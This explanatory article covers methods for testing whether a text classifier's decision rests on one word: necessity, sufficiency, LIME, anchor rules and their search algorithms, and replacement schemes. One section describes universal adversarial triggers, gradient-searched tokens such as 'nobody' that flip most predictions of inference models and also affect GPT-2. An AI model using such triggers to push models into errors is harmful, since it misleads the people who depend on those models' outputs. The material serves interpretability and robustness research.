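# Testing whether a model's decision depends on a single word, with anchor rules and universal triggers

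## What it means for a prediction to depend on one word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are trained on examples rather than given handwritten rules. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, until its outputs mostly match those labels. The trained classifier can be accurate, but it doesn't come with reasons for its decisions. Someone who wants to know why it labelled a film review "positive" has to find out by experiment, and a natural first guess is that the label depended on a single word.

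Anchor rules and universal triggers are two ways to test such a guess. An anchor is a short rule, often a single word, that keeps a prediction the same when the rest of the text varies. A universal trigger is a word or short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text in a dataset. Both methods produce evidence that a particular word caused a model's decision, but they test different versions of that claim.

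### Labels, tokens and black boxes

Most of the examples come from two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the input is an opinion and the label indicates whether it is favourable. In 2013, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues published the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a widely used dataset for this task. It has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences in film reviews.

In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label gives the relation between them. For example, the premise "A woman is playing the violin on a crowded platform" entails the hypothesis "A woman is making music", contradicts "The platform is empty", and is neutral towards "The woman is waiting for a train", which may or may not be true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference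 corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 such pairs.

Before a model processes a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. The list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that this list is fixed before training starts. In the early work on anchors and triggers, a token is usually a whole word, so the difference between tokens and words seldom matters there.

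An experimenter's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only submit text and see the label the model returns, sometimes with a probability. With white-box access, they can also see the model's parameters and compute gradients. A gradient here is a set of numbers that describes how the model's error on a text would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. Gradients can guide a search for words that change the prediction, whereas black-box queries allow only trial and error.

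### Sufficient, necessary and overriding words

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" to this invented review:

> A slow film, but Okafor is superb in it.

Suppose someone claims that a classifier chose its label because of the word "superb". Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that calling a word "important" can predict either that the label will stay as long as the word stays or that the label will change when the word changes. A claim about what happens when the word is added to other texts is a third prediction, and each of the three needs its own experiment.

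The word "superb" is *sufficient* for a positive label if the label stays positive as long as the word remains, whatever happens to the rest of the text. To test this, the experimenter keeps "superb" and replaces the other words, producing copies such as "A long play, but Marsh is superb in it" and "A weak script, and everyone is superb about it". If "superb" is sufficient, the model should label nearly all of these copies positive. A claim of sufficiency is incomplete without a replacement scheme, the rule for producing the copies, because the label may survive mild substitutions but change under harsh ones.

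The word "superb" is *necessary* if the label would change without it. Replacing only that word gives "A slow film, but Okafor is tired in it." If the classifier now outputs "negative", "superb" was necessary, at least when "tired" is the substitute. If the output is still "positive", perhaps because "but" mostly preceded praise in the training data, "superb" was not necessary, even if it seems so to a human reader.

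The strongest claim is that "superb" is *overriding*, meaning that adding it to a review would outweigh the other evidence. The experiment puts "superb" in front of reviews that the classifier labels "negative", such as "The jokes are stale and I left at the interval". A person would still read the result as a bad review, with a stray word attached. If the classifier switches to "positive" for most negative reviews, the word is overriding.

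In symbols, let x be the review, y the classifier's label for it, f(·) the label that the classifier gives to any text, and w the word. Each claim holds to the degree that a probability is close to 1:

- sufficient: P( f(z) = y | z contains w ), where z is a random copy of x under the replacement scheme;
- necessary: P( f(x′) ≠ y ), where x′ is x with a random substitute in place of w;
- overriding: P( f(w + t) = y | f(t) ≠ y ), where t is a random text from a dataset and w + t is that text with w added.

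These probabilities can easily differ. If the review had been "A wonderful film, and Okafor is superb in it", either adjective alone might be enough to keep the label, in which case each is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) gives a real example from a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. In one question, the phrase "how tall" was sufficient for the label NUMBER and no phrase was necessary. In "When did hawaii become a state?", the phrase "When did" was both sufficient and necessary for the label.

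A word can also be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) trained a network on IMDB film reviews. It wrongly labelled as positive a review that preprocessing had reduced to "read book forget movie". Changing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" to "plate" flipped the label, so each was necessary, but a sufficient set needed all three. The researchers used "plate" because the usual replacement, a token for unknown words, received a positive label on its own and was therefore not neutral.

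Confusing necessity with sufficiency can hide a serious fault. Balkır and colleagues argue that a good hate-speech classifier should treat "women" in the sentence "I hate women" as necessary for a hateful label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless. They trained six classifiers on top of BERT, a pre-trained language model, and scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful test sentences. For one classifier, the two words had similar necessity (0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims") but very different sufficiency (0.29 and 0.81). It also labeled as hateful 78% of the neutral or friendly test sentences that mentioned Muslims, against 2% of those that mentioned women. Measuring necessity alone would have shown almost no difference between the two words.

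Papers do not use the terms "sufficiency" and "necessity" uniformly. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal definitions, which Watson and colleagues set out, the probability of sufficiency is the probability that introducing a cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. For a word and a label, this is close to the overriding claim. Balkır and colleagues adopt this definition, but their procedure keeps the word and rewrites its surroundings, using a language model that they trained only on neutral text. The new surroundings therefore tend to favor the other label, and if the hateful label remains, the word has outweighed some contrary evidence. Watson and colleagues' own necessity score is the share of inputs with a given label that contain the word, much like the recall of a search engine. Two papers can thus report "sufficiency" or "necessity" scores that come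 from different experiments, so readers need to check the procedures before comparing the numbers.

All of these claims are about inputs and outputs. A network that works out whom "superb" describes and one that only adds up a score for each word could both pass the same three tests on the Okafor review. Finding out how a network computes its prediction requires separate evidence.

### From word weights to anchors

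Anchors grew out of an earlier method that gives each word a weight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME takes one text and makes many copies of it, each with a random selection of words missing. It queries the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label under study. Then it fits a simple linear model g, a sum of one weight per word present, to those probabilities. The fit minimises

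Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where f(z) is here the classifier's probability for copy z, and π(z) is a factor that counts copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. A cap on the number of words keeps the list short. The output is a handful of words with positive or negative weights, and the method needs only black-box access.

One classifier in the LIME paper separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts, but LIME gave high weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

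But a weight does not establish any of the three claims about a word, or show how far from the original text it still applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin later used their own method, LIME, as a cautionary example. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a review with the phrase "not bad", and a reader who applied that weight to a review with "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too. Balkır and colleagues found a related weakness when they used LIME on the hate-speech classifier described above. Its average weights were 0.018 for "women" and 0.013 for "Muslims", which do not reveal the classifier's bias.

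*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short workshop paper, first proposed the alternative of explaining a prediction by an if-then rule under which changes to the rest of the input almost never affect the prediction. Two of its examples are rules for a system that answers questions about a picture, and in both a single word is sufficient to determine the answer when it plainly should not be. For one photograph, the system answered "banana" to about 95% of varied questions containing "What", including "What is the man made of?". It answered "2" about as often to questions containing "many", whether they asked about people, zebras or planes.

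Two years later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the full method in *Anchors*, with the rule's present definition and an efficient way to search for one. The method takes one text, a classifier to query, a replacement scheme and a precision threshold, which they set at 0.95. It needs no gradients, and returns a set of words from the text, such as {"not", "bad"} for "This movie is not bad". An anchor's precision is the share of varied copies containing those words that keep the same prediction, and the search looks for a rule whose precision reaches the threshold. An anchor is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one prediction and applies only to texts that contain its words. Watson and colleagues prove that an anchor's precision measures sufficiency, and note that the method has no measure of necessity. An anchor consisting of "superb" would therefore support the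 claim that the word is enough to keep the label, but would not show whether the label would change without it.

### Universal triggers

Triggers come from research on adversarial attacks, in which people alter an input to make a model err. Most attacks on text work for one input at a time. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a sequence of tokens that works on every input. Sameer Singh, who co-wrote the LIME and anchors papers, is also a co-author of this one. The search requires a dataset, a target prediction, a trigger length and white-box access to the model, since it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try. It returns a sequence of the chosen length to place before or after any text. The resulting explanation is global because it describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. Once the search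 is over, anyone can use the trigger without access to the model's parameters, and it often works on other models as well.

On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. "Nobody" is an overriding word in the strict sense, since the premise and the original hypothesis were still there in full. It has this effect partly because the way SNLI was created left the word strongly associated with the contradiction label. For sentiment, the researchers excluded openly emotional words from the search, because it could otherwise return a word like "amazing", which would be uninformative. Finding that "superb" overrides the rest of a classifier's input is likewise less surprising than finding that "nobody" does.

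They also attacked systems that answer questions about a passage, using the SQuAD dataset. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a segment of the passage, so the systems predict a stretch of text instead of a label. The trigger contains the answer that the attacker wants.

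A trigger provides evidence about a word added to a text, while an anchor provides evidence about a word already in it. "Superb" could be a good anchor for the Okafor review and still fail as a trigger if the replacement scheme used to test the anchor rarely produced reviews as negative as those used to test the trigger. Neither method tests whether the word is necessary for the prediction, which requires removing or replacing the word itself.

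The percentages in the founding papers were measured on older models. The sentiment classifier in the anchors paper was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one token at a time and updates a running summary. Wallace and colleagues attacked LSTM sentiment classifiers, inference and question-answering networks designed between 2016 and 2018, and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, in versions with 117 million and 345 million parameters. Each of these systems except GPT-2 had been trained for a single task. The definitions, however, apply to any model that turns text into a prediction, which is why Balkır and colleagues could study the same questions in BERT classifiers in 2022.

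## Computing an anchor for one prediction

Each candidate rule in an anchor search is a set A of words from a text x. The search has to measure the precision of these rules on copies of x that the replacement scheme produces. Keeping the number of queries to the classifier f reasonable is difficult, because even a short review has far more candidate rules than a program could test one by one.

### The formal definition

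In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, D is the distribution of random copies that the scheme produces, and D(z|A) is the distribution of copies z that contain every word of A. A rule is an anchor for x if x contains all of its words and

prec(A) = E[ 1( f(z) = f(x) ) ] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z|A)

The term 1(·) equals 1 if the copy gets the same label as the original and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the precision of A. The precision threshold is τ.

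Every text has at least one anchor, because the rule that contains all of its words leaves nothing to replace and so has a precision of exactly 1. That rule applies to hardly any other text, so the definition must also include a preference for rules that apply widely. Ribeiro and colleagues measure how widely a rule applies by its coverage, cov(A), the probability that a copy from D contains all the words of A when those words are not held fixed. In *A Sea of Words*, the first theoretical analysis of anchors, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) instead measure coverage as the share of documents in a corpus that contain the anchor.

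Computing the precision exactly would mean running the classifier on every possible copy. A program can only estimate it from a sample, so the search accepts a small risk δ of being wrong. The full problem is to find the rule A that maximises

cov(A), subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

### A worked example: "This movie is not bad"

Suppose a toy classifier labels a text "positive" if it contains both "not" and "bad", and "negative" otherwise, so it labels "This movie is not bad" positive. For each word outside the rule, the replacement scheme flips a fair coin and, on heads, swaps the word for a meaningless placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues prove that the default sampling in the released anchors code is equivalent to these coin flips.

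With the empty rule, all five words can be replaced. The label stays the same only if both "not" and "bad" are kept, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If the rule fixes "not", the label depends only on whether "bad" is kept, so the precision rises to 0.5. Fixing both words raises it to 1.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.25 | 1 |
| {"movie"} | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {"not"} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
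| {"bad"} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {"not", "bad"} | 1 | 0.25 |
| {"movie", "not", "bad"} | 1 | 0.125 |

Of the 32 possible rules, only the eight that contain both "not" and "bad" have precision 1. Each extra word halves the coverage, so the best anchor is {"not", "bad"} on its own. No single word has a precision near a threshold of 0.95, so "bad" alone is not sufficient for the classifier's label.

Suppose another toy classifier checks only whether the text contains "great", and the text is "This movie is great". The empty rule has precision 0.5, because the replacement scheme keeps "great" half the time. The rule {"great"} has precision 1 and coverage 0.5, so it is a one-word anchor, and "great" was enough for the label under this replacement scheme.

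### Building the rule one word at a time

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible rules, or 32 for the toy sentence and more than a billion for a review of 30 words. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe a greedy search that avoids testing them all. It starts from the empty rule, tries adding each word, and keeps the extension with the highest estimated precision. It repeats this step until a rule passes the threshold. On the toy sentence, the search compares five one-word rules in the first round. "Not" and "bad" tie, so it keeps one of them. If it keeps "not", it compares four pairs in the second round and finds {"not", "bad"}.

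The greedy search can't undo a choice. If the best single word doesn't belong to the best pair, the search never reaches that pair. It also stops at the first rule that passes, so it never compares the coverage of different anchors. For these reasons, Ribeiro and colleagues used a beam search for all the examples and experiments in their 2018 paper. A beam search keeps the B most precise candidates after each round, instead of one, and extends all of them in the next round. When a candidate passes the threshold, it becomes the best anchor if its coverage is higher than that of the previous best. The program also discards any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the best anchor's, since adding words can't increase coverage.

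With B = 10, the beam search is exhaustive on the toy sentence, which has only five words and ten pairs. It finds {"not", "bad"} in the second round, with coverage 0.25. Every three-word rule has coverage 0.125, so the program discards them all and stops. A 30-word review has 435 possible pairs, but the second round considers only the 245 that include at least one of the ten words kept from the first. The search could therefore miss a pair of words that matter only in combination if neither made the top ten alone.

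The published objective maximises an anchor's coverage, but according to Lopardo and colleagues, the released code minimises its length instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter anchors tend to cover more. The two goals are equivalent when coverage is measured on copies of the text varied by coin flips, because coverage then depends only on the number of words in the anchor. They can differ when coverage is measured on a corpus, since two common words may appear together in more documents than one rare word.

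### Choosing which candidates to sample

In each round, the program has to find the most precise candidate rules without knowing the true precision of any of them. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to identify the best of several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. This avoids wasting queries on clearly poor rules, as sampling every candidate equally would. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines the fixed-confidence version of the problem, in which a strategy must identify the best arms with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few draws as possible on average.

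In an anchor search, each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling the arm means drawing one copy that contains the rule's words and running the classifier on it. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the arm's expected reward is the rule's precision.

The algorithm that picks the pulls is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. They compared "racing" strategies, which sample all surviving arms at the same rate and eliminate the losers, with "smart sampling", which uses the results so far to choose the next arm. They found strong evidence in favour of smart sampling, the family to which KL-LUCB belongs. When the aim is to find one best rule, the procedure is as follows:

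1. For every candidate, compute the observed precision, together with a lower and an upper confidence bound on the true precision.
2. Pick out the leader, which is the candidate with the highest observed precision, and the challenger, which is the other candidate with the highest upper bound.
3. If the challenger's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound, stop and choose the leader.
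4. Otherwise, draw another copy for each of these two candidates, update their bounds and return to step 2.

A candidate with a low upper bound is never the challenger, so it stops using up queries. If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the rule A that the procedure selects satisfies

P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The program fills a beam of ten by separating the ten best candidates from the rest. Alibi, Seldon's open-source library, does this by sampling the candidate with the lowest lower bound in the current top ten and the candidate with the highest upper bound outside it.

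The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

If a share p of n copies kept the label, the confidence interval contains every value q for which n × KL(p, q) ≤ β. The number β sets the confidence level and rises slowly with the number of candidates and steps, because more comparisons make a misleading result by chance more likely.

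The search needs many samples when candidate words have nearly equal precision. In the toy sentence, "not" and "bad" both have a true precision of 0.5, so a greedy search has to sample both until their intervals are narrow. With the constants in Alibi's code, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this takes roughly 3,000 copies for each word, even though either choice leads to the same anchor. Doubling ε to 0.2 brings the number below 1,000. A beam of ten avoids the comparison because it has room for all five words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that KL-LUCB can need a very large number of samples in pathological cases, and they suggest increasing ε or δ, or capping the number of samples.

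### How many copies certainty requires

The program checks each selected rule against τ, because the most precise candidate in a round may still not be precise enough to be an anchor. In the first round on the toy sentence, the best candidate has a precision of only 0.5. The program accepts a rule if the lower bound on its precision is above τ and rejects it if the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the program draws more copies.

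The cheapest case is a rule for which every copy keeps the label. With p = 1, the divergence reduces to ln(1/q). For a single rule, considered on its own, a simplified version of the bound sets β = ln(1/δ). The number of copies needed to put the precision above 0.95 with 95% confidence is then given by

n × ln(1/0.95) ≥ ln 20

which requires n to be at least 59. The reasoning can also be put without the formula. If the true precision were only 0.95, the chance that 59 copies in a row would all keep the label is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With 58 copies, the chance is still slightly above 5%.

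Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of copies from 59 to 90. Raising the precision threshold to 0.99 instead increases it to 299. If one copy changes its label, the number rises from 59 to 113 under the same bound. Rules whose precision is almost exactly at the threshold need the most copies. If 98% of copies keep the label, the program needs about 250 of them to be confident that the true precision is above 0.95, but if only 96% do, it needs about 2,700.

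The choice of bound also affects the number of queries. In their 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues compared candidates with Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends on the number of samples but not on the observed share. For a rule that never fails, it would take 600 copies with a Hoeffding bound to draw the same conclusion as with 59 copies and the KL bound. KL bounds save the most queries when precision is high, as it is for anchors by design.

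A real search also has to account for the number of rules it tests. Alibi's code therefore divides δ by 1 + (B − 1) × n, where n here is the number of words in the text. For the toy sentence and a beam of ten, the divisor is 46, which raises the number of copies from 59 to 134.

### The settings and what they change

Besides the threshold of 0.95, Ribeiro and colleagues set B to 10, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. They report that each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and they left the effect of varying B, ε and δ to future work. Alibi's defaults for text, listed in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*, are looser. The default beam width (B) in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base* is 1, which makes the search greedy.

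| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ, precision threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | Longer anchors with less coverage; usually more queries |
| δ, accepted risk of error | 0.05 | 0.1 | Fewer queries; weaker guarantee |
| ε, tolerance when choosing candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 | Fewer queries; less precise candidates may survive |
| B, beam width | 10 | 1 | More queries; less risk of dropping the best rule early |

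Alibi and the paper use the name "tau" for different parameters. Alibi's "threshold" argument is the paper's τ, and its "tau" argument is the paper's ε. A user who mistakes "tau" for the precision threshold and sets it to 0.95 would disable most of the comparison between candidates.

Alibi's acceptance test is also more lenient than the published one. It accepts a rule if the observed precision is at least τ and the lower confidence bound is above τ minus a margin, which is 0.05 by default. An anchor found with a threshold of 0.95 may therefore have a lower bound only just above 0.90. If no rule passes, Alibi returns the most precise one it found, with a warning and a failure marker. Anyone reporting an anchor from Alibi should check that marker and give the observed precision as well as the threshold.

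Alibi tests the empty rule before it adds any words. If nearly all copies keep the label with no word held fixed, the program returns an empty anchor with coverage 1. According to the guide to Alibi's version of the method by Ribeiro and colleagues, this is typical of very imbalanced datasets, where a classifier may give almost every input the same label. An empty anchor is useful for testing a claim about a single word, because it means the label would probably have stayed the same without that word, or any other, being held fixed.

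### What the search finds when the answer is known

A search with this many approximations needs testing on classifiers whose workings are already known. Lopardo and colleagues did this with mathematical proofs and experiments on the released code. Their proofs cover an exhaustive search, which considers every possible rule, applied to classifiers that use only word counts weighted by each word's rarity.

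Some of the results are reassuring. If a classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive search never puts that word in an anchor. If the classifier adds up one weighted score per word, the search selects words with a positive influence and, under mild conditions, takes those with the largest weights first. A classifier might instead label a text positive if it contains "good" or if it contains both "not" and "bad". When all three words are present, the search returns "good" alone because it is the shortest sufficient rule.

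An anchor can leave out a word the classifier needs if the review repeats that word often enough. Suppose a classifier requires both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" several times. Under the rule {"good"}, the label changes only if the coin flips remove every "very". With four occurrences, the chance of this is 1/16, so the rule has precision 0.9375 and misses the 0.95 threshold. With five, the chance is 1/32, the precision rises to about 0.97, and the rule passes, so "very" drops out of the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same change in most of 100 runs of the released code.

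They also compared the released code with the exhaustive search on five kinds of classifier. They measured the overlap between two anchors as the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either. On restaurant reviews averaging 11 words, the average overlap was at least 0.87 for every classifier. On Yelp reviews averaging 133 words, the lowest average was 0.68. The shortcuts in the search therefore affect the anchor more for longer texts, but exhaustive search is impractical there because the Yelp comparison took more than 24 hours.

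The code can also return words that have no influence. Lopardo and colleagues built a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, and ran the code 100 times on one text. "Indie" still appeared in four of the resulting anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the cause, since the exhaustive version provably avoids this error when it uses the true precision.

Anchors are also less stable for very confident predictions. When a classifier is nearly certain of a label, a program can remove many words without changing the label, so several short rules may pass, and the code chooses among them more or less at random. In an experiment with a weighted-score classifier on Yelp reviews, the overlap between anchors and the words of largest weight averaged only 0.35 across all positive predictions, but was 0.80 for predictions in which the classifier's probability was below 0.75. A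 word in the anchor for a confident prediction may therefore be one of several that would have served equally well. Running the search several times with different random seeds is an easy way to check.

### From one prediction to a whole model

A person who wants to understand a whole model would have to read many anchors. Anchors chosen at random overlap or cover rare cases, so Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick, a procedure from their earlier work on LIME. The procedure first computes an anchor for each input in a validation set. It then looks for K anchors that together apply to as many of those inputs as possible.

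The program builds this selection greedily, first choosing the anchor that covers the most inputs, then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. Suppose "great" covers 30 reviews, "great" with "film" covers 25 of the same 30, and "not" with "bad" covers 8 others. After choosing "great", the program adds "not" with "bad", because "great" with "film" would cover no new reviews. The number of covered inputs is submodular, meaning that an anchor never adds more to a selection than it would add to a smaller part of that selection. For objectives of this kind, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible total.

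Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on a classifier of 400 decision trees that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. A single anchor chosen at random covered 4.8% of the test records on average, while ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50%. Ten random anchors would average at most 48% even if none overlapped, so submodular pick must have found rules that were broader than usual as well as different from one another.

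In the 2016 workshop paper, two anchors covered 65% of the inputs in an income dataset and 81% in a hospital readmission dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the models behaved simply over much of these datasets, which favoured the method. All of these figures come from tables, in which every record has a value in every column. Coverage is likely to be lower for text, where most inputs contain only a small fraction of the possible words.

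The selected rules are useful only if they hold on real inputs as well as on varied copies. In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen test records from three tabular datasets, with three classifiers for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and fell below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations, both on the rearrest data. Two anchors that predict different labels can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely because each rule has high precision and the pick favours rules with little overlap. If it happens, they recommend alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising τ.

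## Choosing how the other words are replaced

An anchor's precision depends on the classifier and the replacement scheme together. To see this, take a toy classifier that labels a text "positive" if it contains "great" or another word of praise, such as "amazing", and apply it to "This movie is great". The scheme replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. Suppose a share s of its substitutes for "great" are also words of praise, and none of its substitutes for the other words are. The empty rule then has precision

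1/2 + s/2

For the same classifier and review, the anchor can change with the choice of substitutes. If the only substitute is a meaningless placeholder, the empty anchor has a precision of 0.5, so the search has to add "great" to reach a threshold of 0.95. If 80% of the substitutes are words of praise, the precision is 0.9 and the search still adds "great". If all of them are, the precision is 1 and the search returns the empty anchor, as if no word in the review mattered.

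### One sentence, five anchors

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a tutorial for the Alibi library, shows the same effect on a trained classifier. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word, and it labels 76% of unseen film reviews correctly. It labels this sentence "negative":

> a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification

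The tutorial computes an anchor for that prediction under five settings, all with a threshold of 0.95. Two of these settings use DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, to propose the replacement words.

| Replacement for the other words | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The placeholder "UNK" | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words, from the 100 nearest | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
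| Similar words, from the 20 nearest, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT, all gaps filled at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| DistilBERT, one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

With the placeholder, "flashy" alone seems to determine the label, but in the other four settings the search needs two or three words. This may be because a placeholder outside the classifier's vocabulary adds nothing to the score, whereas a substitute has its own weight, which can be positive. Two of the copies that switched to "positive" had "punchy" in place of "flashy" and "posh" in place of "opaque".

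This demonstration uses one sentence and shows one anchor per setting, so chance in the search could explain some of the differences. The two DistilBERT settings also protected "and", "a", "but" and "in" from replacement.

### Similar words of the same part of speech

In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues replace a word with a random word of the same part of speech, favouring words close to the original in an embedding space, a numerical map that places words used in similar contexts near each other. They describe the resulting sentences as coherent. The method requires a part-of-speech tagger, an embedding and a list of candidate words, but no large model.

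The substitutes are chosen to match the original word, not the rest of the sentence, which makes many of the copies odd. In the Seldon tutorial, one copy contains "exercise arounds style and authorization" and another begins with "thievery" instead of "a". An example in the 2018 paper shows how such copies can mislead. A system answers questions about a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for its answer "dog" is the word "What". The varied questions that support this anchor include "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" A person would answer the floor question differently, so the system's answer reveals a fault. The flowchart question has no right answer, but the reply "dog" raises the anchor's precision just as much.

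Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, point out that replacing a word with a similar one can also hide the original word's effect. For example, replacing "great" with "amazing" will probably not change a prediction. Their explanation method, FRED, instead replaces a word that expresses an opinion with one of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, such as "awful" for "great".

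Opposite-sentiment substitution would be a much harsher test of an anchor than gentle substitution. Gentle substitution keeps the rest of a favourable review favourable, which can help a short anchor reach high precision. When the substituted words have the opposite sentiment, much of the review contradicts the label, so an anchor that still holds is close to overriding the other words. Both tests measure sufficiency, but high precision means far more under opposite-sentiment substitution.

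### The fixed token "UNK"

According to Lopardo and colleagues, the code that Ribeiro and colleagues released doesn't offer the similar-word scheme. By default, it replaces words with the token "UNK", short for "unknown", and it can instead use BERT to predict the missing words. Seldon's Alibi library offers all three schemes, but its default is also "UNK". A person who cites the 2018 paper and runs either program with its default settings is therefore doing a different experiment from the one in the paper.

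UNK replacement requires nothing beyond the queries to the classifier. On average, it replaces half of the words outside the rule with placeholders, so a 30-word review with a one-word anchor contains 14 or 15 of them. For a classifier that only counts known words, this is the same as deleting the words and causes no problems. A network that processes every token in order must also compute something from the placeholders, and it may not have learned a useful way to do so.

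A run of placeholders can push the classifier towards the original label, which raises the precision of every rule and makes anchors too short, or away from that label, which makes anchors too long. Watson and colleagues avoided the unknown token for this reason. An experimenter can check for the problem by submitting a text made up only of placeholders and looking at the label and its probability.

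Researchers raised the same worry about images. Ribeiro and colleagues varied a photograph by keeping the anchored regions and laying another picture over the rest, which they admit is quite unrealistic. An image classifier still predicted "beagle" with high confidence when the dog had no legs or was under water, and they concluded that the network relies on these attributes less than people do. *GANchors* (2019) rejects explanations based on such images as untrustworthy, because mixing two pictures may itself affect the result, and proposes generating realistic images with a neural network instead. The mixed images do show how the classifier behaves on unrealistic input, but an anchor that holds on them may not hold on ordinary photographs.

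*LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that masking random tokens does most harm where meaning depends on several words together, as in judging whether a comment is toxic or a sentence grammatical. The paper is about LIME, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that anchors vary their inputs in a closely related way. A grammaticality classifier is an extreme case. Nearly every copy with placeholders is ungrammatical, so almost any rule would pass for a sentence labelled "ungrammatical" and almost none would for one labelled "grammatical".

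### Words proposed by a language model

A language model can supply substitutes that fit the sentence. The program blanks out some of the words outside the rule, and a model such as BERT assigns a probability to every candidate word for each gap. The program then picks a word for each gap at random, according to those probabilities.

Alibi's guide to its version of the method by Ribeiro and colleagues describes two ways to fill the gaps. Parallel filling runs the language model once and draws each word independently, so the words may not fit together. In the Seldon tutorial, it produced "visually flashy but visually opaque". Autoregressive filling draws one word at a time and takes the earlier choices into account, but it requires many more runs of the language model. It still produced some oddities in the tutorial, such as a copy about an exercise "in movement and breathing".

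Alibi can also save time by reusing masked sentences. With the relevant setting at 0.1, it prepares only 10 masked sentences for 100 copies. According to the guide, this can make the copies less diverse. Reuse also weakens the statistical guarantee, because the confidence bounds in the anchor search assume independent copies. Copies made from the same masked sentence have gaps in the same places, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent copies.

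Even fluent copies can give a misleading precision. The language model predicts the word in each gap from the surrounding words, including the anchor. If the anchor is "vapid", the model may fill nearby gaps with unflattering words, and the label may stay the same partly because of them. The precision then measures the effect of "vapid" together with the words that usually accompany it. The replacement words can also push the label the other way. One of the copies that the tutorial's classifier labelled "positive" described a "deeply enjoyable exercise in imagination". That copy lowers the anchor's precision, but a good classifier might well have changed its label too.

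Lopardo and colleagues tried BERT replacement on 50 restaurant reviews with a three-layer neural network. BERT replacement was ten times slower than UNK replacement and produced longer anchors. In the FRED paper, they add that it brought no significant advantage and that many of the generated sentences were still meaningless. However, the network took only weighted word counts as input. Word order had no effect on its output, and replacing a word with "UNK" was equivalent to deleting it, so fluent sentences were unlikely to help. The result is therefore weak evidence about classifiers that process words in context.

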